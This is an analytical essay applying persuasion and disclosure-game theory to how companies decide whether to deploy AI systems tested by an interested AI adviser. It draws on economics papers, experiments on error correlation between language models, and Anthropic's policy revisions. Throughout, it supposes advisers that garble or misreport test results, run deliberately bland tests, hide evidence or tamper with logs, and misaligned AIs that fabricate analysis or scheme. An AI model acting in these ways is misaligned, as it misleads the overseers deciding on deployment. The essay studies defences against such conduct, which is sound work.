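Suppose a pass raises her posterior to x, somewhere above 0.9. The worst extra information for the adviser would identify some of the safe systems with certainty and leave her posterior for the others just below 0.9. She would then deploy with probability 10x − 9, the same as with a secret bar between 0.9 and 1. An adviser who plans for this worst case therefore runs the perfect test.

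An AI adviser may be less cautious, and it can also learn. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies an adviser that doesn't know what outside source of information the decision-maker has, though the source never changes. Over repeated decisions, the adviser can work out how to persuade her by a procedure similar to binary search. If a company uses the same hidden check on every system, the check will probably become less secret over time.

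The decision-maker may also benefit from randomness in a test she has announced. In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, Lichtig and Mass (2024) consider an adviser that sees which test she has chosen and then decides whether to disclose its evidence. Her best test includes some randomness, even though the most informative test has none, because giving up some information encourages the adviser to disclose more.

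### Rival advisers

The decision-maker could also get evidence from a rival adviser that wants her to decline. Suppose both advisers can run any further tests they like, and she sees the results. If the first adviser's test raises her posterior to 0.9, the rival can retest the systems that passed. It would choose a test that identifies a few safe systems with certainty and leaves the rest just below the bar, so that she declines almost all of them. The first adviser would then want to test the declined systems further. As long as any remaining uncertainty could change her decision, one of the two has a reason to add a test, so she ends up with perfect information and gets the full 0.30.

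Adding a second adviser works only if the two advisers have conflicting goals. If both aimed to get systems deployed, the second would have no reason to improve on a test that already leads to as many deployments as possible. A company would therefore have to train the second adviser to find failures or reward it for finding them, and that adviser would have to be able to run tests good enough to find them.

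Economists have given several formal arguments that competition between advisers helps the decision-maker or at least can't hurt her, including one by Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017). *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) cites these arguments but shows that competition can hurt her when disclosing evidence is costly. In its model, advisers may already hold evidence, which they can disclose or hide but not falsify.

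The result follows because, when two sides hold different beliefs, each expects good information to bring the other closer to its own view. Suppose an adviser privately knows that a system is 80% likely to be safe, and the decision-maker would put the chance at 30% if the adviser disclosed nothing. An outside test passes every safe system and half of the unsafe ones. The adviser thinks the system has a 90% chance of passing, which would raise the decision-maker's estimate to 46%, while a fail would lower it to zero. The adviser therefore expects the test to raise her estimate to about 42% on average.

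If the adviser's payoff equals the decision-maker's posterior, disclosure gains the adviser 0.50 without the outside test but only 0.38 with it. An adviser that must give up 0.45 to disclose will therefore do so only if there is no outside test. With the test, the decision-maker loses the adviser's evidence, and Kartik and colleagues show that she can be worse off overall, even if the outside source is another adviser with the opposite bias.

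When hiding evidence carries a penalty instead, outside information makes advisers more open. For example, an adviser may know that the chance of safety is 10%, while the decision-maker will believe it is 30% if the adviser hides the evidence. Hiding it then gains the adviser 0.20. With an outside test, the adviser expects her estimate to fall to 25%, so hiding gains it only 0.15. If the penalty for hiding is 0.18, the adviser will hide the evidence without the test but disclose it with the test. In this setting, the decision-maker always benefits from another adviser.

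She should therefore make disclosure easy and discourage concealment before adding rival advisers. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A company using AI agents could record every test automatically, so that disclosure takes no effort and an agent would have to tamper with the log to hide anything.

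### Whether another AI counts as independent

Another AI agent could run the check or act as the rival cheaply and quickly, but if both agents make the same mistakes, the second adds little to what the decision-maker already knows.

Bowkis and colleagues treat this as a central difficulty in automating alignment research. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents studies the safety of the next and finally estimates how likely the next agent is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. This estimate depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an indirect measure, such as a score on an honesty test, implies about a system's real behaviour. Another is combining many pieces of evidence whose errors may be related.

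People make errors on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AI agents to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file in a scheming test in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested. They may produce more research than people can review carefully, and eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

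Scientists usually correct such errors through later experiments, but a company that relies on an overly optimistic estimate could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues therefore argue that agents have to perform these tasks reliably from the start. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or break hard tasks into parts that people can judge. But existing methods that split tasks up, such as debates between AIs, have no good way to recombine judgements whose errors are related.

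They give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. Together the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

Suppose each paper would always clear a safe system and would clear an unsafe one half the time. If the papers are independent, an unsafe system has about one chance in 1,000 of getting ten favourable papers, so ten favourable papers raise the decision-maker's probability that the system is safe from 0.3 to 0.998. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory the papers share is wrong, in which case all ten favour the system whether or not it is safe. The correct probability is then only 0.81. If she doesn't realise this, she deploys and loses 0.34 per decision on average. More papers based on the same theory would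 barely help, because they can't reduce the 10% chance that it is wrong.

Errors can be related because agents share weights, training data or a reward model, because human reviewers share biases, or because researchers use the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on each other even if no two appear related. A company could avoid combining so much evidence by having an agent pick the few most important papers, but it would then have to trust the agent's selection. If that agent is the interested adviser, it regains control over what the decision-maker sees.

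Trusting AI-generated research less would make people less overconfident, but it would also make the research less useful. A decision-maker who ignores it entirely stays at her prior of 0.3 and declines every system. To benefit from the evidence, she needs to know roughly how much to discount it.

### How often language models make the same errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found that different models share many of their errors. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so replacing two weak checkers with two strong ones may make the checks less independent.

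*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Although the models come from three different companies, the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. For human forecasters, they are typically 0.1 to 0.3. The result barely changed when the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

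In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

A second test adds less when it shares the first test's errors. Suppose two tests each pass every safe system and 5% of unsafe ones, and the decision-maker deploys only systems that pass both. Either test alone would be worthless to her, because 5% is just above the limit of one in 21, or about 4.8%.

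- If the errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of unsafe systems pass both tests, and the pair is worth 0.30 − 6.3 × 0.0025 = 0.28.
- If the errors have a correlation of 0.77, 0.0025 + 0.77 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 3.9% pass both, and the pair is worth 0.30 − 6.3 × 0.039 = 0.05.

With a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters, the pair would be worth 0.22. None of these studies measured errors in safety tests, so the correlation there could be higher or lower. But judging by these figures, a second model from another company may add much less than its accuracy implies.

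Shared errors are worse if the adviser can predict them. The check that missed 5% of unsafe systems was at least a threat when it was expensive, because its misses were random. Suppose instead that the check is a copy of the adviser, so the adviser knows exactly which systems it will miss. The adviser can then design a test that passes all the safe systems and one unsafe system in 21, all of them from the group that the check misses. The check would clear every system that passes this test, so the decision-maker has no reason to buy it at any price. She gets nothing, as in the persuasion benchmark.

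She can still learn from several models by paying attention to their disagreements. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so some model had the right answer in about 90% of the cases where the majority vote was wrong. A majority vote discards this information, but she could use it by investigating when the models disagree. She would need people or some other reliable source to settle the disputed cases, and the models might disagree on many questions that the majority gets right.

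She can also measure whether two tests share their errors by running both on systems she knows to be unsafe. The adviser should have no part in choosing these systems. If the correlation between the tests' errors were 0.77, she would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one system pass both tests after trying 76 systems, whereas she would need 299 to confirm that a single test misses at most 1% of unsafe systems.

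## The view that the list of permitted tests should be restricted

The decision-maker can also forbid some tests, so that the adviser can't run the one that suits it best. She could write a list of permitted tests and require the adviser to run one of them exactly as written. Or she could set a ceiling on how much a test may reveal but leave the adviser free to garble the results. In *Experimental Persuasion*, Ball and Espín-Sánchez analyse both cases, first with an adviser that can only choose from a fixed set of experiments and then with one that can also garble the outcome.

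The effect of restricting the list depends on what the decision-maker can enforce. Bilotta, Carnehl and Preusser (2026), in *Delegated Information Provision*, argue that rules about admissible evidence in practice often set only an upper limit on what the adviser reveals, because the adviser can still withhold evidence, run a test imperfectly or report only broad categories. An AI agent told to run a listed test might use prompts too bland to provoke misbehaviour, or report a hundred scores as a single "pass".

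### What a list can do

A decision-maker who permits only one test has chosen the test. If it passes every safe system and one in 42 unsafe systems, it is worth 0.15 per decision to her, the same as if she ran it herself.

An adviser that always wants deployment picks the weakest test on the list that still gets systems deployed. If the decision-maker lists a perfect test as well as the one-in-42 test, the adviser runs the one-in-42 test and she still gets 0.15. The only reason to list both is that the perfect test may not be feasible. A list with only the perfect test is worth 0.30 if that test is feasible and nothing otherwise, so she should add the weaker test if she thinks the perfect test has less than a 50% chance of being feasible.

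Even a very weak test on the permitted list can defeat the restriction if the adviser may repeat it. Suppose a test passes 21.8% of unsafe systems. One pass raises the decision-maker's posterior only to 0.66, well short of her bar of 0.9, so the adviser gains nothing by running it once. But if the adviser may run it twice with fresh scenarios, and the errors are independent, only 4.8% of unsafe systems pass both times. The two runs together are equivalent to the adviser's preferred test, and the decision-maker gains nothing.

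*Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* (Ni, Shen and Tang, 2023) studies how an adviser can get around a list by running permitted experiments one after another, choosing each in light of the earlier results. In some cases, the adviser does as well as it would with no list. If the number of experiments is unlimited and a best sequence exists, the adviser can follow one that depends only on what the decision-maker currently believes. The decision-maker therefore has to specify how many tests the adviser may run and in what order, as well as which ones.

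A list is attractive mainly because the decision-maker can study the tests beforehand. She is more likely to misjudge how many unsafe systems pass a test if an AI agent wrote it yesterday than if she has used it for a year.

### How a ceiling can help

A decision-maker can sometimes gain by making the best available test less informative. *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (Ichihashi, 2019) shows when. In its model, a designer, who may be acting for the decision-maker, sets the most informative experiment that the adviser can run. The adviser then picks that experiment or any garbling (a noisier version) of it.

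One of Ichihashi's examples has three equally likely states. Here, each state is a kind of AI system, listed with the payoffs from deploying it. Declining to deploy gives both sides a payoff of 0.

| | Sound system | Flawed system | Dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Adviser | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With no ceiling, the adviser runs a test that only the dangerous systems fail. The systems that pass are equally likely to be sound or flawed, so the decision-maker gains nothing on average by deploying them.

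Suppose that no test may distinguish flawed systems from dangerous ones. The best remaining test shows only whether a system is sound. The adviser could garble it by passing some of the other systems, but half of those are dangerous, so on average it would gain nothing. It therefore runs the test unaltered, and the decision-maker deploys exactly the sound systems. Her payoff rises from 0 to 1/3, the full value of perfect information. She loses nothing from the restriction because she would decline flawed and dangerous systems alike, and only the adviser had a use for telling them apart.

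Ichihashi finds the best ceiling by considering a reversed game, in which the adviser makes the decision and the decision-maker chooses what it learns. She would let it learn only whether the system is sound, and it would then have no reason to deploy an unsound one. Ichihashi proves that when there are two actions and some ceiling can help her, the best ceiling is always the experiment she would choose in the reversed game. The adviser has no reason to garble the results if it would act on each of them as she wants.

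Choosing a ceiling usually involves a compromise. In another of Ichihashi's examples, a product is worth between −3 and 2 to a consumer, with every value equally likely, and the seller's payoff from a sale is 2 higher than the consumer's. With no ceiling, the seller recommends everything worth more than −2, and the consumer gains nothing on average. The best ceiling reveals only whether the product is worth more than −1. Products below that point are worth −2 on average, so the seller gains nothing on average from selling them. The consumer's average payoff rises to 0.3, compared with 0.4 under perfect information, while the seller's falls from 1.6 to 1.5.

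### Why no ceiling helps in the deployment example

The adviser in the deployment example wants every system deployed, safe or not. If it made the decision itself, it would deploy the system regardless of what it learned, so the decision-maker gains nothing from the flipped game. Ichihashi proves that no ceiling can help a decision-maker whose adviser prefers the same action in every state.

An adviser can get around a ceiling on how informative a test may be by misreporting some results. Suppose the most informative test allowed passes one unsafe system in 42. A pass would raise the decision-maker's posterior that the system is safe to 0.947, above the 0.9 she needs to deploy. The adviser therefore reports one fail in 41, chosen at random, as a pass. One unsafe system in 21 then passes, her posterior after a pass is exactly 0.9, and she again gains nothing from the test. If the ceiling allowed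 only tests less informative than the one-in-21 test, no result could raise her posterior to 0.9, and she would never deploy.

A test is worth 0.15 to the decision-maker when it is on the list of permitted tests and she can stop the adviser from garbling it. The same test is worth nothing if it only sets a ceiling on how informative the adviser's test can be, because the adviser can then run a noisier version of it.

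A more moderate adviser wouldn't change this. Ichihashi shows that when there are only two states, such as safe and unsafe, no ceiling can raise the decision-maker's payoff, however many actions she has (provided the adviser has a single best test). Any test the adviser wouldn't garble is then no more informative than the one it would have chosen freely. With three actions, the flipped game is also no longer a reliable guide. In Ichihashi's counterexample, it suggests that both sides can gain, but only if the decision-maker learns the state. Once she knows the state, she prefers a third action that hurts the adviser, so the adviser would rather tell her nothing.

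A decision-maker can sometimes benefit from limiting her own actions even when limiting the tests fails. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, give the example of a professor who calls two graduates equally great until the hiring committee says it can interview only one. In their model, the adviser may want too many approvals, but it prefers approved candidates to be good. With two states and two actions, a tighter limit on how often the decision-maker can approve never hurts her, as long as she can still approve exactly the good candidates. In the deployment example, setting the cap on approvals discussed earlier at 30% would lead such an adviser to run the perfect test. With three states, though, they give an example where a tighter limit makes her worse off.

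### When the adviser does not know her bar

Bilotta and colleagues consider a situation in which a ceiling always helps, even though the adviser wants approval in every state. Unlike in the deployment example, quality can take any value from 0 to 1, and only the decision-maker knows her bar. Approval is worth the system's quality minus her bar, so she approves if the quality she expects after the test is at least as high as the bar. The adviser doesn't know the bar because he is uncertain about her circumstances, such as how much a delay would hurt her company, whereas she set the secret bar discussed earlier by lottery to discipline him.

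In the main case, the adviser thinks the decision-maker's bar for approval is probably in the middle and is less likely to be near either end. Her chance of approving therefore follows an S-shaped curve, climbing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as expected quality rises.

Because the curve flattens at the top, the adviser loses little by letting an excellent system look merely good, and it gains more by letting a mediocre one share the same label. At the bottom, where the curve bends upwards, the adviser does better by revealing exactly how poor each system is. It therefore reveals the quality of every system below some cut-off and puts all the others in one group, a pattern called upper censorship.

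Bilotta and colleagues work through a case in which all qualities are equally likely and the bar follows a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is hump-shaped and centred on 0.5. The adviser's cut-off is 0.25. The decision-maker learns the exact quality of each system in the worst quarter, but only that the rest average 0.625. This recovers 59% of the value of perfect information.

### Why the useful ceiling reveals different things

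A ceiling can raise her share above 59% only if it is neither more nor less informative than the adviser's favourite test. If the ceiling is more informative, the adviser garbles it to reproduce that test. If it is less informative, so is every test the adviser can still run, and she is worse off. A ceiling that cannot be ranked against the favourite can help because it prevents the adviser from revealing something it would have revealed and leads it to reveal something it would have hidden.

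Bilotta and colleagues prove that in their main case the best such ceiling leads to double censorship, which has two quality cut-offs. The decision-maker learns the exact quality of any system below the lower cut-off. For any other system, she learns only whether it falls between the two cut-offs or above the upper one.

In the worked example, the lower cut-off is 0 and the upper one is 1/3, so the test becomes pass or fail at 1/3. The adviser would prefer to put the systems between 0.25 and 1/3 in the top group, but it can no longer tell them apart from the worst systems. The failing group averages only 1/6, so adding any of it to the top group would lower that group's average too much to be worthwhile. The top group therefore contains only systems above 1/3, and its average rises to 0.667.

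The table gives the results for several rules in this example.

| Rule | Average quality in the top group | How often she approves | Value recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 0.625 | 52.6% | 59% |
| No distinctions between 0.22 and 0.26 | 0.630 | 52.6% | 60% |
| No distinctions between 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.650 | 52.5% | 67% |
| No distinctions below 1/3 | 0.667 | 51.9% | 70% |
| Pass or fail at 0.5, as a ceiling | 0.625 | 50.8% | 40% |
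| Pass or fail at 0.5, run exactly as written | 0.750 | 50.0% | 80% |

The second row illustrates why a small restriction always helps the decision-maker in the main case. Systems between 0.22 and 0.26 are nearly alike, so she loses almost nothing by being unable to tell them apart. But the restriction slightly raises the average of the top group, which contains about three quarters of all systems. As the band narrows, the loss shrinks much faster than the gain, so a narrow enough band is always worthwhile.

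The last two rows show that a ceiling can leave the decision-maker worse off than having none. A pass mark of 0.5, which sounds more demanding than 1/3, would recover 80% if the adviser had to run the test as written. When it is only a ceiling, the adviser reports a third of the fails as passes, and she ends up with 40%. To set a good ceiling, she needs to know how quality varies and what the adviser believes about her bar.

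The decision-maker also has to keep to the restriction. Once the adviser reports that a system is below 1/3, she would like to know how far below. If the adviser expects her to lift the restriction for such systems, it will go back to the test it prefers.

Bilotta and colleagues illustrate a ceiling with a legislature that makes prosecutors describe defendants as innocent, somewhat guilty or very guilty. Guilt varies evenly from 0 to 1, and each label covers a third of the range. A prosecutor can merge the two upper labels and call everyone above 1/3 "guilty". If judges' standards vary like the bars in the worked example, this is the prosecutor's best response, and the judge gets the same 70% as under the best ceiling. The line between "somewhat" and "very" therefore has no effect. The judge benefits because the prosecutor can't make distinctions within the lowest third.

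### When no ceiling helps even then

If the adviser knows her bar exactly, the gain disappears, because the adviser then aims for an expected quality just high enough for approval and no ceiling can make it aim higher. This agrees with Ichihashi's result, and it means a company that publishes its approval bar gives up the benefit of a ceiling.

A ceiling also fails if the adviser would reveal nothing when left alone, since revealing nothing is always permitted. It can also fail if the adviser's payoff is highest at two particular beliefs and lower at any belief between them. If quality varies enough, the adviser's favourite test produces exactly those two beliefs. A ceiling that rules out that test can only move the resulting beliefs into the range between those two, where they tell the decision-maker less.

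More generally, Bilotta and colleagues find that a ceiling helps when the adviser, left alone, would reveal some range of qualities exactly but not all of them, and when small changes in the decision-maker's beliefs matter to the adviser. The conditions they prove sufficient are somewhat narrower, and an adviser that chose to run only pass-or-fail tests would not meet them.

### Limiting what an AI is shown

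A company can also restrict an AI by withholding data from it. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, ask how much data to show an AI that may be aligned or may want to do harm. Unlike the adviser in the persuasion model, their AI can lie about what the data mean, as long as its claims agree with what the decision-maker already knows.

In one example, a risky treatment helps 40% of patients. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth -1, and not treating is worth 0. The decision-maker shows the AI an attribute that divides patients into two groups, containing 40% and 60% of them, and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment.

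In the best case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and the AI reports this. The decision-maker treats exactly the right patients and gains 0.4 per patient in the population. In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI claims that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. This claim fits what she knows, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. She treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient in the population.

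Fudenberg and Liang call this choice the trust point. At the distrust point, she shows the AI nothing and gets 0 in both cases. A hedge point lies between them, where the attribute picks out just under 20% of patients. The AI can then no longer pretend that the larger group should be treated, because at least half of that group, or more than 40% of all patients, would have to need treatment. It can at most have the smaller group treated, which gains 0.2 in the best case and loses 0.2 in the worst.

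The best choice depends on how likely the AI is to be misaligned. The table's best case assumes an aligned AI, and its worst case assumes a misaligned one.

| What she shows the AI | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute that picks out 40% (trust) | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| An attribute that picks out almost 20% (hedge) | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
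| Nothing (distrust) | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, there is no separate hedge point. The possible combinations of best and worst case lie on a straight line, and each unit of possible gain adds one unit of possible loss. For example, if 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute picks out only 1% of all patients, the AI can cause at most that 1% to get treatment they don't need. It cannot get the other 99% treated, because it would have to claim that about half the population needs treatment. But an aligned AI can also help at most 1% of patients.

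A smaller subgroup therefore reduces the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. In the deployment example, the possible loss is nine times the possible gain. If the AI can influence the decision on 1% of systems, the decision-maker gains at most 0.01 per decision and can lose 0.09. She should use the AI only if the chance of misalignment is below 10%, whether the subgroup is 1% or 30% of systems.

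She can improve the odds by choosing the kind of information she shows. Fudenberg and Liang consider attributes that can prove that a patient needs treatment but not that a patient doesn't. An aligned AI can still point to patients who certainly need treatment, but a misaligned AI can't single out a group in which nobody does. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the AI is as likely to be misaligned as not. With no limit on what the attribute can prove, using the AI brings no gain on average. The best attribute of this kind picks out 16% of patients. In the best case they all need treatment, and in the worst case 16% of them do, so the average gain is about 0.03 per patient.

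Later versions of the paper add limits on the decision-maker's own decisions. In an April revision, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let her fix how many patients in each group will get treatment. She then always trades best case against worst case one for one, if the attributes can prove anything. In the 40/60 example, a treatment rate of 40% would reduce the worst loss from 0.6 to 0.4, because the AI could no longer have the larger group treated. In the June revision, Fudenberg and Liang keep both kinds of limit and again favour one-sided information.

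These results assume the worst case, in which the misaligned AI wants to do as much harm as possible, knows exactly how the attribute relates to need, and gets the relationship that suits it best. An adviser that merely leans towards deployment would do less damage. But the model doesn't depend on honest reporting, so it covers an AI that fabricates its analysis, which a ceiling on tests does not.

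### New systems need new tests

The obvious objection to a restricted list is that people write tests for failures they have already seen, and a new AI system may fail in ways that no listed test would detect. The list would then prevent a well-meaning adviser from running the experiment that would reveal the failure.

For frontier systems, this is a good reason to prefer a required test, to which the adviser may add others, over a closed list. If the decision-maker can't judge the additions, she could require every system to pass a listed test and use the added tests only to block systems. With the one-in-42 test on the list, a misaligned adviser would add nothing and she would get 0.15. A well-meaning adviser with a perfect new test would catch the remaining unsafe systems, and she would get 0.30. An adviser biased against deployment could abuse this rule by inventing tests that every system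 fails, so she would need a way to overrule a test that fails systems she knows to be safe.

A ceiling works better for new tests than a list does, because the decision-maker can define it by what tests may not reveal. Bilotta and colleagues show that she only has to forbid distinctions within the middle group, since the adviser will group the top systems together anyway. A test that nobody had thought of when she wrote the rule is then allowed if it doesn't reveal those distinctions. The difficulty is checking that a new test doesn't reveal them indirectly, for instance through a score that correlates with them.

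The decision-maker could also regulate approvals instead of tests. The rule in *Screening for Choice Sets* combines a minimum standard with a cap. Once the adviser can produce good enough evidence, it gets a fixed chance of approval. A better test doesn't raise that chance, but it improves her choice of which cases to approve. New tests then help her, and she doesn't have to list them in advance.

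## Whether people keep to their rules and discount selected evidence

A cap on approvals protects the decision-maker only if she keeps to it when a promising system arrives after the cap has been reached. An independent check doesn't require her to keep to a rule, but she has to recognise when the adviser's evidence is weak enough to need checking. The defences therefore depend on people's ability to keep an announced rule when breaking it looks better, and on their ability to discount evidence that an interested party selected. Economists have tested the second ability in the laboratory, and the safety policies of AI companies offer some evidence about the first.

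### Evaluators who know that the sample is selected

In *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) turned Di Tillio and colleagues' model of selective sampling into a game. Each of two bins holds 50 balls, which are all red or all blue with equal probability. A researcher opens one bin, and an evaluator sees the colour. The evaluator can then implement a project, which earns her a point for every red ball in the two bins, or keep a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher gets 100 points if the evaluator implements the project.

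In the first 30 rounds, the researcher chose a bin blindly. In the next 30, he first saw the colour of one bin, so he could open that bin if it was red and the other if it was blue. Eighteen pairs of people played this game, and another 18 evaluators played with a robot researcher that always selected this way.

The human researchers followed the same strategy 84% of the time. A rational evaluator who accounts for this strategy should no longer give up 70 points for the project after seeing a red bin, because the project is then worth 67 points on average instead of 75. She should not give up even 10 points after seeing a blue bin, because it now means that both bins are blue.

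| What she sees, and what she can keep | Researcher | Implemented after a blind choice (theory: 100%) | Implemented after a selected choice (theory: 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bin, 70 points | Human | 51% | 46% |
| Red bin, 70 points | Robot | 65% | 46% |
| Blue bin, 10 points | Human | 60% | 43% |
| Blue bin, 10 points | Robot | 88% | 37% |

The evaluators adjusted in the right direction, but by much too little. Both changes were statistically significant when the researcher was a robot, but neither was when the researcher was human, which suggests that evaluators discount better when they know exactly how the researcher selects evidence. Even with the robot, nearly half accepted a red bin they should have turned down.

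The researchers gained from these mistakes. When the evaluator could keep 70 points, selection should have cut the researchers' chance of approval to zero, but it raised it from 29% to 34%. Evaluators gained two or three points from selection when they could keep 10 or 40, as the theory predicts, but lost 1.6 when they could keep 70. In that case they averaged 68.4 points, less than the 70 they would have had by ignoring the evidence. This case is the most like a deployment decision because the evaluator's bar for approval is high.

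### How much of the necessary discount people make

An AI agent can choose from far more than two samples. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) varied how many samples an adviser could choose from in an experiment with 414 students. The adviser sees whether an urn is red or yellow and draws lettered balls from it. A ball marked A comes up in 45% of draws from a red urn and 10% of draws from a yellow one. The adviser shows one ball or up to three to the decision-maker, who then estimates how likely the urn is to be red. The decision-maker earns more on average if her estimate is accurate, while the adviser earns more the higher it is.

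When the adviser drew only one ball and it was an A, the decision-makers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, almost exactly what Bayes's rule gives. When the adviser drew 50 balls and showed an A, they put it at 64%. But 50 draws from a yellow urn contain at least one A more than 99% of the time, so an A from an adviser that always shows its best ball is almost no evidence that the urn is red.

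Farina and colleagues also calculated the best response to what the advisers actually did. The decision-makers made 64% to 80% of the necessary adjustment for a larger pool. In three of the four treatments with selection, their estimates were 10 to 12 percentage points too high on average, even though they had already played at least 15 rounds and had seen the colour of the urn after each one. Someone who approves a few AI systems a year gets much less practice, and she may never learn whether the systems she declined were safe.

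A larger pool made the evidence worse, and people also used it less well. When the adviser could show three balls out of ten, the correlation between the urn's colour and the decision-maker's estimate was 0.62. With three out of 50 it was 0.15, although a perfect reader of the same messages would have reached 0.39. Showing three balls instead of one helped a lot when the pool held ten balls but had no significant effect when it held 50. A decision-maker who faces an agent with thousands of trials should therefore try to limit the pool or draw the sample herself.

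In the treatment with three balls out of 50, about 17% of advisers showed their best evidence when the urn was red but avoided misleading evidence when it was yellow. They made the messages more informative than theory predicts, and they earned less than those who always showed their best evidence. Alignment training might produce an AI with the same reluctance to mislead, but a decision-maker can't assume it has.

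Geng and Guan, in *Disentangling Probabilistic and Strategic Errors*, studied games in which a persuader with private information chooses between a more accurate test and a less accurate one. The receiver sees both the choice and the result. She has to work out what the choice reveals about the persuader's information, and then update on the result. For 64% to 86% of receivers, depending on the setting, mistakes about the choice did more damage than mistakes about the result. Among the 224 receivers, those who had taken a course in probability or statistics updated more accurately. A course in game theory made no significant difference to how well people interpreted the persuader's choice. Guan (2024), in *The Errors behind Being Persuaded*, reports that the two kinds of error are largely unrelated, so training a decision-maker in statistics may leave her just as easy to mislead through the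 choice of test.

Advisers sometimes overestimate how sceptical people will be. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, advisers who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information, because they expected people to be suspicious of whatever they left out. The people they advised did not become more suspicious. An AI that learned from experience how people respond would lose this reason to disclose unfavourable information.

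### Promises that the adviser can undo

Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested whether people consider how firmly an adviser is committed to its experiment. Their 384 subjects played a version of the prosecutor example. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and the adviser earns $2 if the decision-maker guesses that the ball drawn is red. The adviser first announces how its message will depend on the colour. It then sees the ball and can secretly change the plan, but the announced plan still determines the message with a known probability, which was 20%, 80% or 100%.

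The decision-makers understood that the announced plan mattered less when it was less likely to apply. When it was certain to apply, they guessed red more often the more strongly the message favoured red. When it applied only 20% of the time, their guesses hardly responded to what the plan implied.

The decision-makers still made many mistakes, and so did the advisers. With full commitment, theory predicts a correlation of 0.50 between the colour and the guess, whether or not the adviser can send a false message. When false messages were possible, the advisers sent enough information for a correlation of 0.34, and the decision-makers achieved 0.22. When the advisers could stay silent but could not name the wrong colour, the figures were 0.77 and 0.68. Making reports verifiable therefore helped people much more than theory predicts.

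The decision-makers' inconsistency could have helped them. Most guessed red once the evidence passed some personal threshold, but the thresholds varied. An adviser facing such a group does best to send more information than it would to a perfectly rational person, much as it does when the approval bar is secret. Lizzeri and colleagues calculate that the adviser's best reply would have allowed a correlation of 0.60 when false messages were possible, but the human advisers fell well short of that.

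*Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory* (Nguyen, 2017) is another test of the prosecutor example. In pilot sessions, Nguyen also found that decision-makers behaved as the theory predicts while advisers seemed to choose their strategies at random. Nguyen then reduced the options to four for the main experiment, which had 84 subjects. A capable AI may be much better at persuasion than these students were, so the experiments could understate the risk. Lin and colleagues had OpenAI's model o3 play a persuasion game and told it to care only about its own payoff. This can show how a model plays, but measuring how well people resist an AI adviser requires human decision-makers.

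In the same experiment by Lizzeri and colleagues, advisers readily abandoned their announced plans. When the announced plan applied 80% of the time and false messages were possible, the advisers' plans would have allowed a correlation of 0.43. The correlation fell to 0.02 once advisers had seen the ball and could change their plans. They broke their promises for a dollar or two, and a company may have billions at stake.

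### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company originally wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

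In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework and said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, rules for external review of those reports and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

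Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2, five weeks after version 3.0. It was at least the sixth version in under three years. Anthropic's policy page, last updated in May, says that the governance of AI risk should be "iterative".

People disagree about whether this was a breach. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, argues for judging each revision on its merits, and says it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons" but not hard to change every policy. A commenter on LessWrong objects that the original policy read as unconditional, and that the company could have said if it depended on what competitors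 did.

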